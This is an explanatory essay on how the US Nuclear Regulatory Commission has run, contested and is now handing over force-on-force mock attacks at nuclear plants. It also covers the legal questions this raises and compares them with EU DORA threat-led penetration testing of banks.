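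The first argument seems the better reading of the text, because it is hard to see why section 73.55(a) would set a general objective if the detailed paragraphs already covered everything it required. The second argument rests more on fairness. The NRC had treated an approved plan as sufficient for more than fifteen years, and a company that had hired guards on that understanding could reasonably complain if the agency changed its position after a poor exercise result.

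### Cancellation and dissent

In 1998 the NRC cancelled the programme with 11 sites still untested. The reactor office had proposed the cut during the budget process, and the agency's senior managers had approved it. The commissioners then voted for the budget, but nobody had pointed out the cut to them. Jackson wrote to Markey that the reasons were shrinking resources and a wish to reduce unnecessary burdens on licensees. Lyman says the industry was embarrassed by the results and pushed the NRC to stop. Jackson did not mention lobbying in the letter, although the industry also saw the programme as an "unnecessary burden".

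Orrik filed a formal dissent, which the NRC calls a differing professional view. An index of the file published by the NRC (2024) dates it to 7 August 1998 and a second dissent to 21 August. Thomas Dexter, Bruce Earnest and Dennis Schaefer, security specialists in one of the regional offices, filed the second. They and six other employees also signed a memo supporting Orrik's dissent.

The dissenters argued that the regulations, as the NRC applied them, did not ensure that plants could defeat the design basis threat. They said the mock attacks made up for this because plants voluntarily improved their defences before or after an evaluation, though one dissenter added that some plants later dropped the improvements. This defence of the programme was risky, because if its main benefit was getting plants to do what the NRC could not otherwise make them do, an industry lawyer could describe it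 as a way around the backfit rule.

The three-member review panel came close to that conclusion. It agreed with the dissenters that there was a "significant inconsistency" between the approved plans and the duty to defeat the design basis threat, and it wanted the NRC to resolve this as soon as possible, by order or by a new rule. It expected the necessary changes to be limited. But it thought the upgrades might count as backfits, so it advised the NRC to stop the evaluations, which the dissenters were trying to save, until the agency had settled the legal question.

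By then the dispute was public. The *Los Angeles Times* had quoted Orrik as saying that a team had simulated sabotaging enough equipment to melt a reactor core. On 4 November 1998, the date of the panel's report, the NRC insisted in a statement that it had not weakened its security requirements. Six days later Jackson ordered the staff to reinstate the programme. In December the director of the reactor office adopted all of the panel's recommendations except the one to end the evaluations.

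The revived programme sharpened the legal conflict because plants could now defend themselves only with the guards their security plans promised. Jackson, writing for the NRC (1999), told the American Jewish Congress, which had protested against the cancellation, that future evaluations would specifically test the protection those commitments provided and would clarify the licensee's responsibility under section 73.55(a). Plants had previously used extra guards, so the results did not show whether their plans were adequate. Under the new terms, a loss would be direct evidence that the plan the NRC had approved was inadequate.

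### What the industry and its critics told the commissioners

At the briefing on 5 May 1999, industry representatives complained that the NRC's mock attacks created new requirements without anyone writing a rule. None of them claimed that the NRC lacked the power to hold the attacks. John McGaha, the chief operating officer of Entergy's nuclear subsidiary, said that when one plant fixed a weakness, others copied the fix before their own evaluations, until it became "a de facto requirement" throughout the industry. He said that the week before, an inspector at Entergy's Arkansas plant had asked the company to enlarge its security force and write the increase into its plan.

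Ralph Beedle of NEI said plants were spending millions of dollars to prepare, although the regulations hadn't changed. He and McGaha showed the commissioners two photographs. The first showed a gun turret inside a plant's security fence, one of about five the plant had added. The second showed a gate meant to delay attackers by ten seconds, but the plant had posted the combination beside the gate's keypad.

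Commissioner Edward McGaffigan asked whether NRC inspectors were imposing backfits, in which case the companies should have been objecting, or whether the companies were doing this on their own. Beedle thought it was a combination. That answer weakened the industry's case, since the backfit rule limits what the NRC may require and can hardly cover precautions that a company takes unprompted. But the two were hard to separate. Commissioner Greta Dicus pointed out that once the NRC identifies a vulnerability, licensees tend to treat fixing it as a requirement, even if the agency has not officially made it one.

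Jackson suggested that Beedle tell the plants not to add defences before their evaluations. Beedle replied that he could tell them so all day, but they would answer that his licence wasn't at risk. It isn't clear that theirs were either, since the NRC had taken no enforcement action after any of the earlier evaluations. Samuel Collins of the reactor office suggested a more plausible motive for adding defences, saying that failing an evaluation damaged public confidence in a plant even if it had no regulatory effect.

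Among the critics, Leventhal asked that the evaluations have enough authority behind them for the NRC to impose fines. Greenberg thought the existing rules were sufficient but supported a new one that would remove any doubt and make clear that compliance with paragraphs (b) to (h) was not a "safe haven". Jackson was sympathetic and said she had been pressing the staff on their interpretation of section 73.55(a), and that a clarification might be useful.

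Rosano and his colleagues had a proposal ready for a regulation that would require each plant to hold small drills every quarter and a larger exercise every two years, and to upgrade its security when these exposed vulnerabilities. The plants would run the exercises, and NRC inspectors would attend many of them. In February Orrik had filed another dissent, calling the staff's recommendations weak and noncommittal. But by May he had told the commissioners that the proposals were "reasonable and responsible", provided the NRC carried them out and kept its own people present to offset the pressure on plants to cut costs. Lyman writes that the NRC dismissed Orrik's concerns, but doesn't mention that Orrik changed his mind. In its follow-up instructions, the commission also stressed that the NRC should continue to observe some of the drills and exercises.

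### Three questions from the commission

On 29 June 1999 the commissioners told the staff to plan a rule. In a memorandum from their secretary, Annette Vietti-Cook, they also asked three pointed questions about how the programme had reached this state. Travers answered in October.

They first asked why the NRC had let plants defend themselves with much more than their licences required, without at least checking whether the required minimum was adequate. Travers explained that plants had said other armed staff were always on site, escorting vehicles or controlling access, and would join the fight in a real attack. This had seemed reasonable early on, but became less so as armed staff did fewer of these jobs. The NRC had ended the practice that spring.

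The commissioners then asked, "Why is requiring a plant to meet its original licensing basis a back-fit?" The wording was closer to Greenberg's view, because it assumed that plants had been required from the start to be able to defeat the design basis threat. Travers replied that the commission had approved the existing plans, so requiring an upgrade would change the staff's regulatory position and impose something new on the licensee. He stated the backfit argument clearly but didn't defend its weak step, because he did not explain why approving a plan should settle whether the plant could actually protect itself.

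Finally, the commissioners asked why inspectors were not checking compliance with all of section 73.55. Travers said they were. Routine inspections covered paragraphs (b) to (h), and the mock attacks, like the programme before them, covered paragraph (a). This is hard to reconcile with what he had just written about backfits. If a mock attack was an inspection for compliance with section 73.55(a), a plant that lost had failed the inspection, and requiring improvements would only have restored compliance.

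Travers attached a draft rule that would have avoided the problem in future. Each licensee would have a clear duty to identify its target sets, write attack scenarios, hold drills and force-on-force exercises, and correct any weakness they revealed, upgrading its security commitments "where necessary". Because the licensee would write the scenarios, it would control the design of the attack.

The NRC then chose a slow schedule for its exercise rule. One of Travers's options would have produced a final rule in about 21 months and left a wider review of reactor security for later. He recommended combining the two in a three-year review, so that the NRC could first decide what counted as radiological sabotage and how to treat insiders. The commission agreed in November 1999. The faster schedule would have produced an exercise rule by about August 2001.

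### The industry's programme and Quad Cities

During that review, the commission asked its staff to consider replacing the NRC's exercises with an industry programme that the agency would evaluate. Under NEI's *Safeguards Performance Assessment Program* (2000), an industry draft from that October, a plant would select its target sets, write its own attack scenarios and hold a full exercise every three years. It would give the NRC at least six months' notice so that inspectors could watch.

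Parts of the draft were stricter than the old evaluations. A plant could use only as many guards as its security plan specified, and over each three-year cycle it had to test its defences against the full range of attackers' abilities on an NRC list. The scoring was generous, though understandable given what a target set is. If attackers destroyed five of a set's six components before the guards stopped them, the plant had still succeeded. Orrik and Lyman raised the larger objection that a plant in charge of the scenarios had every reason to write ones it could win.

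The question was still unsettled when a test at Quad Cities, a Commonwealth Edison nuclear plant in Illinois, forced the commission to take a position on enforcement. NRC's *Pre-SDP/Enforcement Panel on Quad Cities Security Issue* (2000) records that the plant's guards fought four mock attacks between 1 and 4 May 2000, and that two exposed problems. In June the staff opened an enforcement case. In its *SDP/EA Request & Strategy Form* (2000), the NRC charged that the licensee had "failed to demonstrate compliance" with section 73.55 during the evaluation.

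NRC officials disagreed about what to do next. The regional office objected to grading mock attacks on the agency's new scale for the significance of inspection findings, because the resulting grades did not match those in other areas of regulation. The reactor and enforcement offices thought that declining to enforce the violation would be inconsistent with recent practice. The agency had issued no violations for lost exercises up to 1998, so this view suggests that the staff had started to accept the argument that a plant that lost was breaking the rules.

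The NRC staff took the case to the commissioners in a paper that proposed sending Commonwealth Edison an inspection report with an apparent violation and a preliminary white finding, one step more serious than green on the agency's colour scale. The company would then have had a chance to respond at a conference.

The commissioners' decision of 25 January 2001, recorded in Vietti-Cook's memorandum, let the staff issue the report only after removing every reference to enforcement of an apparent violation. It also barred the staff from citing any plant under section 73.55(a) based on force-on-force findings "at this time". The staff could still grade the findings and cite plants under other parts of section 73.55. The commissioners said they fully expected licensees to fix the deficiencies through their own corrective-action programmes.

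This was a policy decision, not a ruling that a plant that lost a mock attack had complied with the law. The commissioners wrote that the subject needed a "fundamental re-analysis", and they told the staff to look at how the NRC applied its rules to the fuel factories when clarifying section 73.55(a). They also asked for a more detailed account of what the design basis threat assumed about the attackers' knowledge and attributes. That account would have been important to any plant accused of a violation, because losing to attackers more capable than the design basis threat would not prove that it had broken the rule. For the time being, a plant could lose a mock attack without the NRC citing it for failing to protect against the design basis threat, which was what the backfit side wanted.

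To encourage plants to try out the industry's programme, the commissioners told the staff in the same memorandum to consider exempting volunteers from the associated fees and giving them some leniency in enforcement. Lyman believes the NRC was on course to adopt the industry's proposal until the attacks of September 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular. The memorandum is consistent with that view, although the commission had not yet decided what the permanent rule would require.

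### Did any plant refuse?

No licensee is recorded as refusing a mock attack. The industry could have raised the subject at the May 1999 briefing, but it didn't come up in almost three hours of discussion. The 11 plants not evaluated by 1998 were waiting their turn when the NRC cancelled the programme, and one of them, Watts Bar in Tennessee, held its exercises as soon as the programme resumed. McGaha came closest to resisting, arguing that it was premature to continue the evaluations, even in modified form, until the NRC had reconsidered the design basis threat and what guards should have to do. Jackson closed the meeting by saying she did not expect the evaluations to stop.

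In practice, a licensee could easily have refused to take part. It supplied both the attackers and the guards, so without its cooperation the NRC would have had no exercise to observe.

Plants probably cooperated because refusing would have been worse for them than losing an exercise. A plant that lost could expect to spend money on improvements but not to receive a notice of violation, while refusing would have made the NRC and the public suspect it was hiding something. Companies also depended on the NRC for their licences and many other decisions, and few would have wanted to fight it over an exercise.

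If a plant had refused, the NRC could probably have compelled it, but it would first have had to create a duty to take part. It had written an exercise rule for the fuel factories in 1988, and nothing in the dispute suggests it lacked the power to write one for reactors. It could also have issued an order, which both Rosano and the review panel discussed as a way to make plants upgrade their defences. The backfit rule would have slowed this down. Rosano told the commissioners that a requirement to hold drills would itself be "clearly a back-fit", because it would be new, so the agency would have had to justify the test as well as any improvements that followed from it. The plants' record in the mock attacks would have given it plenty of evidence.

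## Does US law now require the nuclear regulator to run the attack itself?

The 2005 law orders the NRC to "conduct" security evaluations that include mock attacks, but it never states who must run the attacks. The NRC ran them for twenty years, so the omission hardly mattered until April 2026, when the commission decided that after 2028 the agency should watch exercises run by the plants instead.

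### Orders, a statute and a rule

After September 2001 the NRC suspended its mock attacks and tightened its security requirements by order. NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2006), a proposal to turn most of these orders into general regulations, lists four. The first, in February 2002, imposed interim protective measures, and the second, in January 2003, dealt with vetting people who have access to a plant. The NRC issued the other two on 29 April 2003, one covering guard training and the other enlarging the design basis threat. Plants rewrote their security plans to comply, adding patrols, guard posts and barriers and checking vehicles farther from the plant. The NRC finished approving the new plans on 29 October 2004 and launched its redesigned mock attacks the following month.

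The new plans eased the old dispute over whether a plant could lose a mock attack and still comply with the law. In 1999 the NRC was relying on plans it had approved years earlier and had not always checked against the threat. By late 2004 every plant had a recent plan, written for the enlarged threat. But no law required the NRC to keep testing whether these plans worked, and it had already cancelled its tests once.

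Congress created that obligation on 8 August 2005 by adding section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act. Lyman credits the advocacy of Representative Edward Markey, to whom Jackson had defended the NRC's record in the 1990s.

The licensees' own duty to hold exercises came later. NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), the final version of the 2006 proposal, required each plant to hold its own force-on-force exercise every year, which no regulation had done in the 1990s. It took effect on 26 May 2009 and gave existing plants until 31 March 2010 to comply.

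### Section 170D, clause by clause

Nearly every duty in section 170D falls on the commission. This table paraphrases the text in the U.S. Code's *Security evaluations* (2014):

| Clause | What it provides | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Security evaluations at least once every three years, at each facility in the classes the commission considers appropriate, to assess whether the private guard force can defend against the design basis threat | The commission, which "shall conduct" them |
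| (b)(1) | The evaluations must include force-on-force exercises | The clause names nobody |
| (b)(2) | The exercises must simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable" | The clause names nobody |
| (b)(3) | In conducting an evaluation, mitigate any potential conflict of interest that could influence the result, as the commission finds necessary and appropriate | The commission |
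| (c) | Ensure that the licensee corrects material defects in its guards' performance | The commission, though the licensee does the correcting |
| (d) | Permission to suspend an evaluation that would compromise security at a time of heightened threat | Nobody, since this is a power |
| (e) | A report to two congressional committees every year on the results and the corrections | The commission |

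Clause (a) gives the NRC considerable discretion over which facilities it tests. In its report to Congress for 2025, the NRC treated that choice as its own, and it currently tests power plants and the two factories that handle highly enriched uranium. New kinds of reactor may make the choice contentious. According to Lyman, the NRC now allows owners of new reactors to rely on local police instead of providing their own security force. Evaluations under clause (a) are meant to assess a private security force, so it is unclear what they would assess at a reactor without one.

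Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act places no duties on licensees. Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations requires the holder of a reactor licence to permit inspection of its records, premises, activities and nuclear materials, as far as the purposes of the Act require. Those purposes clearly cover a security evaluation, since section 170D is part of the Act. Section 50.70 alone probably would not oblige a plant to field a second guard force or lend its employees as umpires. But section 73.55 separately requires a plant to demonstrate its guards' abilities on request, and the NRC could probably impose any other necessary duties by order.

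It is less certain that a plant would have to admit the mock attackers. Section 50.70 covers the commission's authorised representatives, and a team managed by the industry may not qualify. This has mattered little in practice because the plants' trade association and two plant owners supply the attackers. It could matter if the NRC hired a team that the industry disliked.

### What the staff proposed in February 2026

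The NRC had been reducing its share of the attacks for more than a decade. In 2014 it cut its exercises from three per inspection to two and began observing one run by the licensee to replace the third. In 2018 the commissioners asked for a plan under which the NRC would run only one exercise and examine one of the licensee's more closely. The staff sent them a plan in May 2019, the commissioners approved it five years later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, at the start of the current three-year cycle.

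By then the staff was revising the NRC's reactor security rules. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, had directed the agency to do so to reduce "unnecessary burdens". In March 2025, NEI had asked only that licensees be allowed to draft the scenarios for NRC-run exercises. On 31 July it asked the NRC to stop running exercises at power plants altogether. According to the NRC, NEI repeated this request in September but said that, as a fallback, it would support a system in which the agency set the main parameters, the licensee wrote the detailed scenario and the agency approved it.

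The staff chose something close to the fallback. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (SECY-26-0015, 3 February 2026) kept the NRC in charge of the attacks and proposed going back to two NRC-run exercises, held during a single visit, and no longer observing the licensee's exercise. The staff argued that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack, so most of the guards hardly take part. If something went wrong with that exercise, inspectors would have to come back, because they would not have evaluated the plant as section 170D requires.

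Licensees that wanted a bigger role could write the scenario, the attackers' detailed plan and the umpires' instructions. The NRC would still choose the target sets, the routes of attack and the attackers' capabilities, and anything the licensee wrote would need its approval. The NRC staff expected most if not all licensees to choose the bigger role.

The staff also proposed to stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". Inspectors would still record weaknesses and check that the licensee corrected them, but a plant would no longer receive a green finding just because the attackers had won. The staff argued that simulations and pauses can distort a result, and that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and arguments over scenarios.

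The paper announced two further changes that the staff could make without a vote. The first was a scoring method to cap the number of design-basis-threat capabilities that a scenario may use against a plant. The industry would develop it from a method that the Department of Energy uses. The second was to stop acting out certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as getting in through narrow gaps in a security boundary, and to assess them in other inspections. The staff admitted that both changes could create a perception that the exercises don't test the full threat. With the first change, that perception would be accurate whenever the cap kept a scenario from using capabilities that the design basis threat allows. The staff answered that the exercises would still simulate the threat to the maximum extent practicable, which is the wording of clause (b)(2).

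### What the commission decided in April

The commissioners accepted most of the paper but changed who would run the attacks. Their decision appears in Safford's memorandum of 2 April 2026:

| Matter | Staff proposal | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| NRC-run exercises per inspection, 2026 to 2028 | Two | One |
| NRC inspection of a licensee-run exercise, 2026 to 2028 | Drop it | Keep it, but use fewer inspectors and more technology |
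| Labels for results | Drop them | Approved |
| Larger role for licensees in writing scenarios | Allow it | Approved |
| After the 2026 to 2028 cycle | No proposal to end NRC-run exercises | Observe a single exercise that the licensee conducts |

The changes in the middle rows began in 2026. NRC's *Change Notice 26-026* (2026) records that the agency issued a new inspection procedure for force-on-force exercises on 5 June. The old procedure nominally took 393 hours of inspectors' time. The staff estimate that the new one would take 112 to 176 hours with a single exercise, depending on whether the licensee or the NRC writes the scenario.

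The last row describes a plan for the next cycle, which should begin in 2029. The staff must explain by June 2028 how the transition will work. Under the memorandum, the NRC is expected to stop providing both the laser equipment and the mock adversary force. The commissioners will receive the staff's plan as an information paper, so they will not need to vote again. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* that the commission is generally leaving future changes to its reactor oversight programme to the staff, unless a majority of commissioners decides that a change raises a policy question.

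The memorandum directs the NRC to adjust its oversight promptly if licensees' performance declines significantly. It doesn't specify what decline would count as significant, or whether NRC-run attacks could return. A decline may also be harder to measure, because the labels that let the NRC count ineffective exercises are being eliminated.

The plan for 2029 looks a lot like the industry-run programme that NEI drafted in October 2000. Two differences are that plants must now hold exercises every year and that a statute now governs what the NRC does.

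According to the February paper, the agency's Office of the General Counsel had "no legal objection" to a proposal in which the NRC would run two exercises and approve every scenario. As Lyman points out, ending NRC-run exercises was not among the paper's options, so the lawyers' review tells us little about the April decision. The paper and the decision are easy to confuse, and one version of Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) attributed the phase-out to the staff. The commissioners may have received separate legal advice before they voted.

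### The case for letting plants run the exercises

The NRC's public explanation is mostly about efficiency. Its 2026 fact sheet, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, describes the mock attacks as making better use of licensees' resources while the agency keeps its "review and approval authority". That is a fair description of the exercises up to 2028, but the fact sheet omits the NRC's plan to stop running them afterwards.

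Jeremy Groom, the acting director of the NRC's reactor office, gave Nuclear News a better argument. He said that licensees know their plants better than the NRC does, so their involvement should make the scenarios more realistic. He also thought that both sides would learn more from an unscored exercise. NEI had similarly called this a more constructive kind of oversight than pass-or-fail grading. Some in the industry added that the arrangement that began in January 2026, with one NRC-run exercise and one observed exercise, already gave the agency enough opportunities to judge a plant. They saw the staff's return to two NRC-run exercises as a step backwards.

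Someone who knows a site well can plan a better attack on it, but can also plan one that the guards are sure to beat, and has a reason to if the company would have to pay to fix whatever the exercise exposes. Dropping the findings weakens that motive but doesn't remove it, because repairs cost far more than a green finding. The NRC's own staff listed uneven scenario quality and doubts about independence among the drawbacks of letting licensees write scenarios, and they were considering a system in which the NRC would still pick the targets.

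Groom said the NRC would "still pick what the target is" and would never give up all control. If that remains true after 2028, the new exercises will be considerably more independent than the licensees' current annual exercises, but the April memorandum does not commit the NRC to keeping that role.

### Does "conduct" mean "run"?

In the commission's favour, the word "conduct" in clause (a) applies to security evaluations, whose purpose is to assess a guard force, and an inspector can do that by watching the guards fight. Clause (b)(1) requires the evaluations to "include" exercises without assigning the exercises to anybody, although Congress wrote "the Commission shall" in other clauses. Similarly, if a law required fire inspectors to conduct inspections that include alarm tests, few people would think an inspector broke it by watching the caretaker press the button.

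Past practice gives this reading some support. The NRC has never run every part of an exercise itself, and the industry already supplied the attackers and umpires when Congress wrote the section in 2005. Congress also seems to have assumed in clause (b)(3) that people with a conflict of interest would be involved, because otherwise there would be nothing to mitigate. When the NRC proposed its new security rule in 2006, it listed a requirement to perform force-on-force exercises among the provisions that would implement the 2005 Act.

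The opposite reading starts from the word "include". If the commission must conduct the evaluation and the exercise is part of it, the commission must conduct the exercise too. The history also supports this reading. When Congress acted, the NRC had recently relaunched its own exercises, after cancelling them once and then considering an industry substitute. A statute that let the NRC switch to watching the industry's exercises would have protected the programme from cancellation but not from the change that NEI had proposed in 2000. The NRC's 2006 proposal also described the Act's conflict-of-interest duty as applying to "NRC-conducted" exercises, which suggests that the agency then assumed it would conduct them. In the April memorandum, the commission distinguishes exercises that the NRC conducts from those that licensees conduct.

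The word "conduct" alone doesn't clearly favor either side. I doubt a court would find that the text plainly forbids observation, and the history is suggestive but doesn't establish a rule.

The other requirements in clause (b) are harder for the commission to meet. In the Union of Concerned Scientists statement *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the planned exercises to professional wrestling and argued that they would introduce conflicts of interest that violate the commission's mandate from Congress. The statute allows a conflict of interest if the NRC mitigates it. But the NRC uses none of its usual safeguards, such as independent attackers, when it observes a licensee's exercise, so it would need to replace them. Clause (b)(3) lets the commission decide what mitigation is necessary and appropriate, but a decision that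 none is needed would be hard to justify.

Clause (b)(2) may be harder still to satisfy. It requires the most faithful simulation of the threat that is practicable, and seven completed cycles of NRC-run exercises show that a trained attacking team and calibrated laser equipment are practicable. The NRC would therefore need to explain an exercise that used less practised attackers and the plants' own, less consistent equipment. It could reply that "practicable" takes account of cost, and that the extra expense is hard to justify after twenty years of improvement at the plants.

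Much therefore depends on the plan due in June 2028. The NRC can plausibly say that it is conducting the evaluation if it still picks the targets, approves the scenarios and requires attackers who don't work for the plant. If it only sends a couple of inspectors to watch, Lyman's reading looks much stronger.

### Who could take the NRC to court?

Plant owners asked for the change, so they are unlikely to sue. The likelier challengers are people who live near plants, groups they belong to, or a state government. They would have to show that the change injures them by raising the risk of successful sabotage, and federal courts are wary of injuries that depend on what an unknown criminal might do. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court said a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", although it has also accepted a "substantial risk". However, in 2009 a federal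 appeals court did consider a challenge to the NRC's revised design basis threat by the advocacy group Public Citizen and others, and ruled for the agency on the merits.

That case concerned a formal rule. The Hobbs Act, the usual route for challenging the NRC, gives a party to a licensing or rulemaking proceeding sixty days to ask an appeals court to review the final order. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Texas could not challenge a nuclear waste licence because the state had not been a party to the NRC's licensing proceeding. The April decision is an instruction to the agency's staff and did not come out of such a proceeding, and the NRC could argue that it is not a final order. If it is one, the deadline passed in early June 2026.

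A challenger could instead rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to compel an action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. The Supreme Court held in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) that courts can do this only when the action is discrete and legally required. A duty to conduct an evaluation at each covered facility every three years seems discrete enough. The NRC would answer that it had conducted the evaluation by observing the exercise. The court would have to interpret "conduct" itself, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

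The NRC might also argue that it has discretion over how it inspects plants. *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) held that an agency's refusal to take enforcement action is presumptively unreviewable, but that Congress can limit that discretion. A statute that uses "shall" and sets a three-year deadline looks like such a limit. The wording of clause (b)(3) helps the NRC more, because a court would probably hesitate to second-guess safeguards that the NRC had found appropriate. A challenger would have a better chance if the NRC adopted none.

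A lawsuit would be much stronger in 2029 than in 2026. The NRC is still running mock attacks, and a judge could reasonably want to see the transition plan first. A plant whose last NRC-run exercise was in early 2026 would pass the three-year mark in early 2029, and a challenger could then point to a specific evaluation that the NRC had arguably failed to conduct.

Congress could settle the question sooner by adding a few words to clause (b)(1). The NRC told the two committees about the planned transition in its report for 2025. Senators also raised some broader concerns at a hearing in May 2026, asking whether staff cuts and the push for efficiency would lead to skipped steps in licensing, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told the hearing that the agency was losing its most experienced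 people.

Those losses could make the April decision difficult to reverse, whatever a court or Congress decides. In 1998 Jackson could restore the mock attacks within months because Orrik and his team were still there. Under the April memorandum, the staff must find ways to use security specialists outside the security oversight programme, and Lyman reports that the NRC is eliminating the office it set up after September 2001 to oversee security.

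### Will plants still have to hold exercises?

Once the NRC only observes, the licensee's annual exercise will matter more, because that is what inspectors will go to see. Appendix B requires this exercise, and the agency can amend that appendix. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its security regulations, including those on cybersecurity, access to plants and training. It estimated that the whole package, which also includes changes to drug testing and rules on tired workers, would save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said in an NRC statement released with the proposal that the old regulations reflected "the threats and technologies of the past".

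The proposal's summary of its main provisions mentions training but not force-on-force exercises. The annual exercise requirement is in the appendix on security staff training, so a final rule could still change it. If the NRC weakened or removed the requirement, section 170D would still require an exercise at least every three years, and the agency would have to either order plants to hold one or resume running its own.

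Changing the definition of failure could matter just as much. Lyman writes that under the proposal, a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 would not count as radiological sabotage if projected public radiation doses stayed within set limits. NEI made a similar argument about the mock attacks of the 1990s. Section 170D would not prevent such a change, because it requires the NRC to test plants against "any applicable design basis threat" and lets the agency define that threat.

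The rule does not appear to be final yet. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, published a schedule with the proposal due on 23 February 2026 and the final rule on 23 November. The proposal came out about four months late, and the public had until 27 July to comment. In October the NRC described a different rule, on reusing military and Energy Department test data, as its first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order. Until the agency finishes the security rule, the 2009 rule still requires the annual exercise.

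## How do regulators of banks, airports, telecoms and infrastructure compel tests?

Since 17 January 2025, Articles 26 and 27 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) have required important financial firms to undergo covert attacks on their live computer systems. A firm chosen by its regulator "shall carry out at least every 3 years" a threat-led penetration test, in which hired attackers imitate criminals or spies. DORA makes the firm responsible for testing, unlike Section 170D, which gives that duty to the American nuclear regulator.

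In May 2018, before DORA made such tests compulsory, the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a framework for such attacks that national authorities could adopt. DORA required the detailed rules to follow that framework. Those rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), took effect in July 2025. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) states that only DORA and the delegated regulation bind banks, and that the framework explains how to comply. An extra test that a bank undergoes voluntarily does not count toward the compulsory one.

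### Which firms have to be attacked

The delegated regulation names the firms that must be tested unless their regulator finds that their importance or risk doesn't justify it:

- banks that regulators class as systemically important, globally or nationally, and members of their groups
- payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and electronic money companies above that level or with more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding
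- central securities depositories, which record who owns securities, and central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in case one defaults
- the electronic trading venue with the most business in each country, and any with more than 5 percent of the EU market
- the largest insurers, measured by premiums, reserves and assets

Regulators can add other firms, such as crypto companies, if the same factors justify it. The ECB decides for the large banks it supervises directly. Other firms answer to their national regulator, or to a single testing authority if their country has set one up. Anneli Tuominen, a member of the ECB's supervisory board, wrote in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* (2026) that the first three-year cycle had begun and that more than 80 banking groups had received notice. Three years is the default, but a regulator may ask a firm to test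 more or less often.

### Why the attackers use live systems

An ordinary penetration test usually looks for technical flaws in one system, often in isolation. It can find an unpatched server, but it won't show whether an employee would open a malicious email, whether anyone would notice the intruder, or whether the night shift would know whom to call. Testing a copy of a bank's systems would also miss these things, because no staff use the copy for their work. DORA therefore requires the attack to take place on "live production systems" that support the firm's critical or important functions.

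For the same reason, the delegated regulation keeps the test secret from the staff who defend the network, called the blue team. They learn about it after it is over, unless the authority's test managers agree to tell them earlier. Only a small control team inside the firm, the firm's board, the attackers, the company that supplies intelligence about likely threats, and the authority may know about the test, and they use a code name where possible. Nuclear guards, by contrast, know which week their mock attack will come.

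The Commission lists system crashes, lost or altered data and service interruptions among the risks of attacking live systems. DORA leaves the firm fully responsible for the impact, and the testers must carry insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. They may not deliberately interrupt a critical function, and the ECB expects contracts to forbid blackmail, bribery and threats against employees, although a real attacker might try any of these. The control team can suspend the test if it threatens serious harm.

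### One bank's test from start to finish

Lindeman Bank is an imagined Dutch bank under the ECB's direct supervision. It gets its notification letter on 1 February 2027 and uses all the time the rules allow:

| Step | Time allowed | Lindeman's date |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a project plan and name the person in charge | Three months from the letter | 1 May 2027 |
| Submit the proposed scope | Six months from the letter | 1 August 2027 |
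| Gather intelligence and plan the attack | No fixed limit, though the intelligence work usually takes about four weeks | August to October 2027 |
| Carry out the attack | At least 12 weeks | 1 November 2027 to 24 January 2028 |
| Attackers' report | Four weeks after the attack | 21 February 2028 |
| Defenders' report and joint replay | Ten weeks after the attack | 3 April 2028 |
| Summary of findings and repair plan | Eight weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete, here on 17 April | 12 June 2028 |

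The attack is the only stage with a minimum length. The other fixed limits are deadlines, so a quicker bank could finish much sooner.

Lindeman first forms a control team led by a senior security manager. The team lists all the bank's critical functions, chooses payments and online banking for the test, and explains why it left the others out. The board and the ECB must both approve the list. The team then hires an intelligence company and a red team. Before signing, it must show the ECB, which can block the hire, that the red team's manager has at least five years' experience, that two other members have at least two years each, and that the company can supply five references.

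The intelligence company looks for whatever a real attacker could find, such as stolen passwords for sale, gossip employees have posted online, and ways into the building. It proposes attack scenarios, and the head of Lindeman's control team selects at least three. Together, these must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. Lindeman picks a gang that wants to send a fraudulent payment, a foreign spy agency that wants customer records, and saboteurs who want to take online banking offline. One scenario could have been based on an attacker that doesn't exist yet. Each scenario has "flags", the objectives the red team tries to reach. The saboteurs' flag would be gaining the ability to switch the service off, since the red team isn't allowed to actually do it.

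In November the red team emails a payments clerk a link to a fake login page. The clerk ignores it, and five weeks later the red team still hasn't got in. The control team then gives the red team a "leg-up", in this case an ordinary employee's login, which a real attacker might have spent a year getting. Without it, the test would reveal nothing about Lindeman's inner defences, a problem American nuclear exercises can also have. The red team must record the leg-up in its report so readers can tell how much help it had.

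In the eighth week an analyst on the blue team spots unusual traffic and raises the alarm. A member of the control team is senior enough at the bank to hear about it and stop colleagues from calling the police. The control team then proposes a way to continue in secret, which the ECB's test manager has to approve. After the attack ends in January, both sides replay it step by step and try some ideas the red team didn't have time for.

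Lindeman submits its summary and repair plan more than 16 months after the letter arrived. If the ECB is satisfied with the process, it issues an attestation that the test met the legal requirements, which doesn't mean the bank defended itself well. Lindeman could receive one even if the testers captured all its flags, while a bank with excellent defences might be refused one because its blue team had found out about the test.

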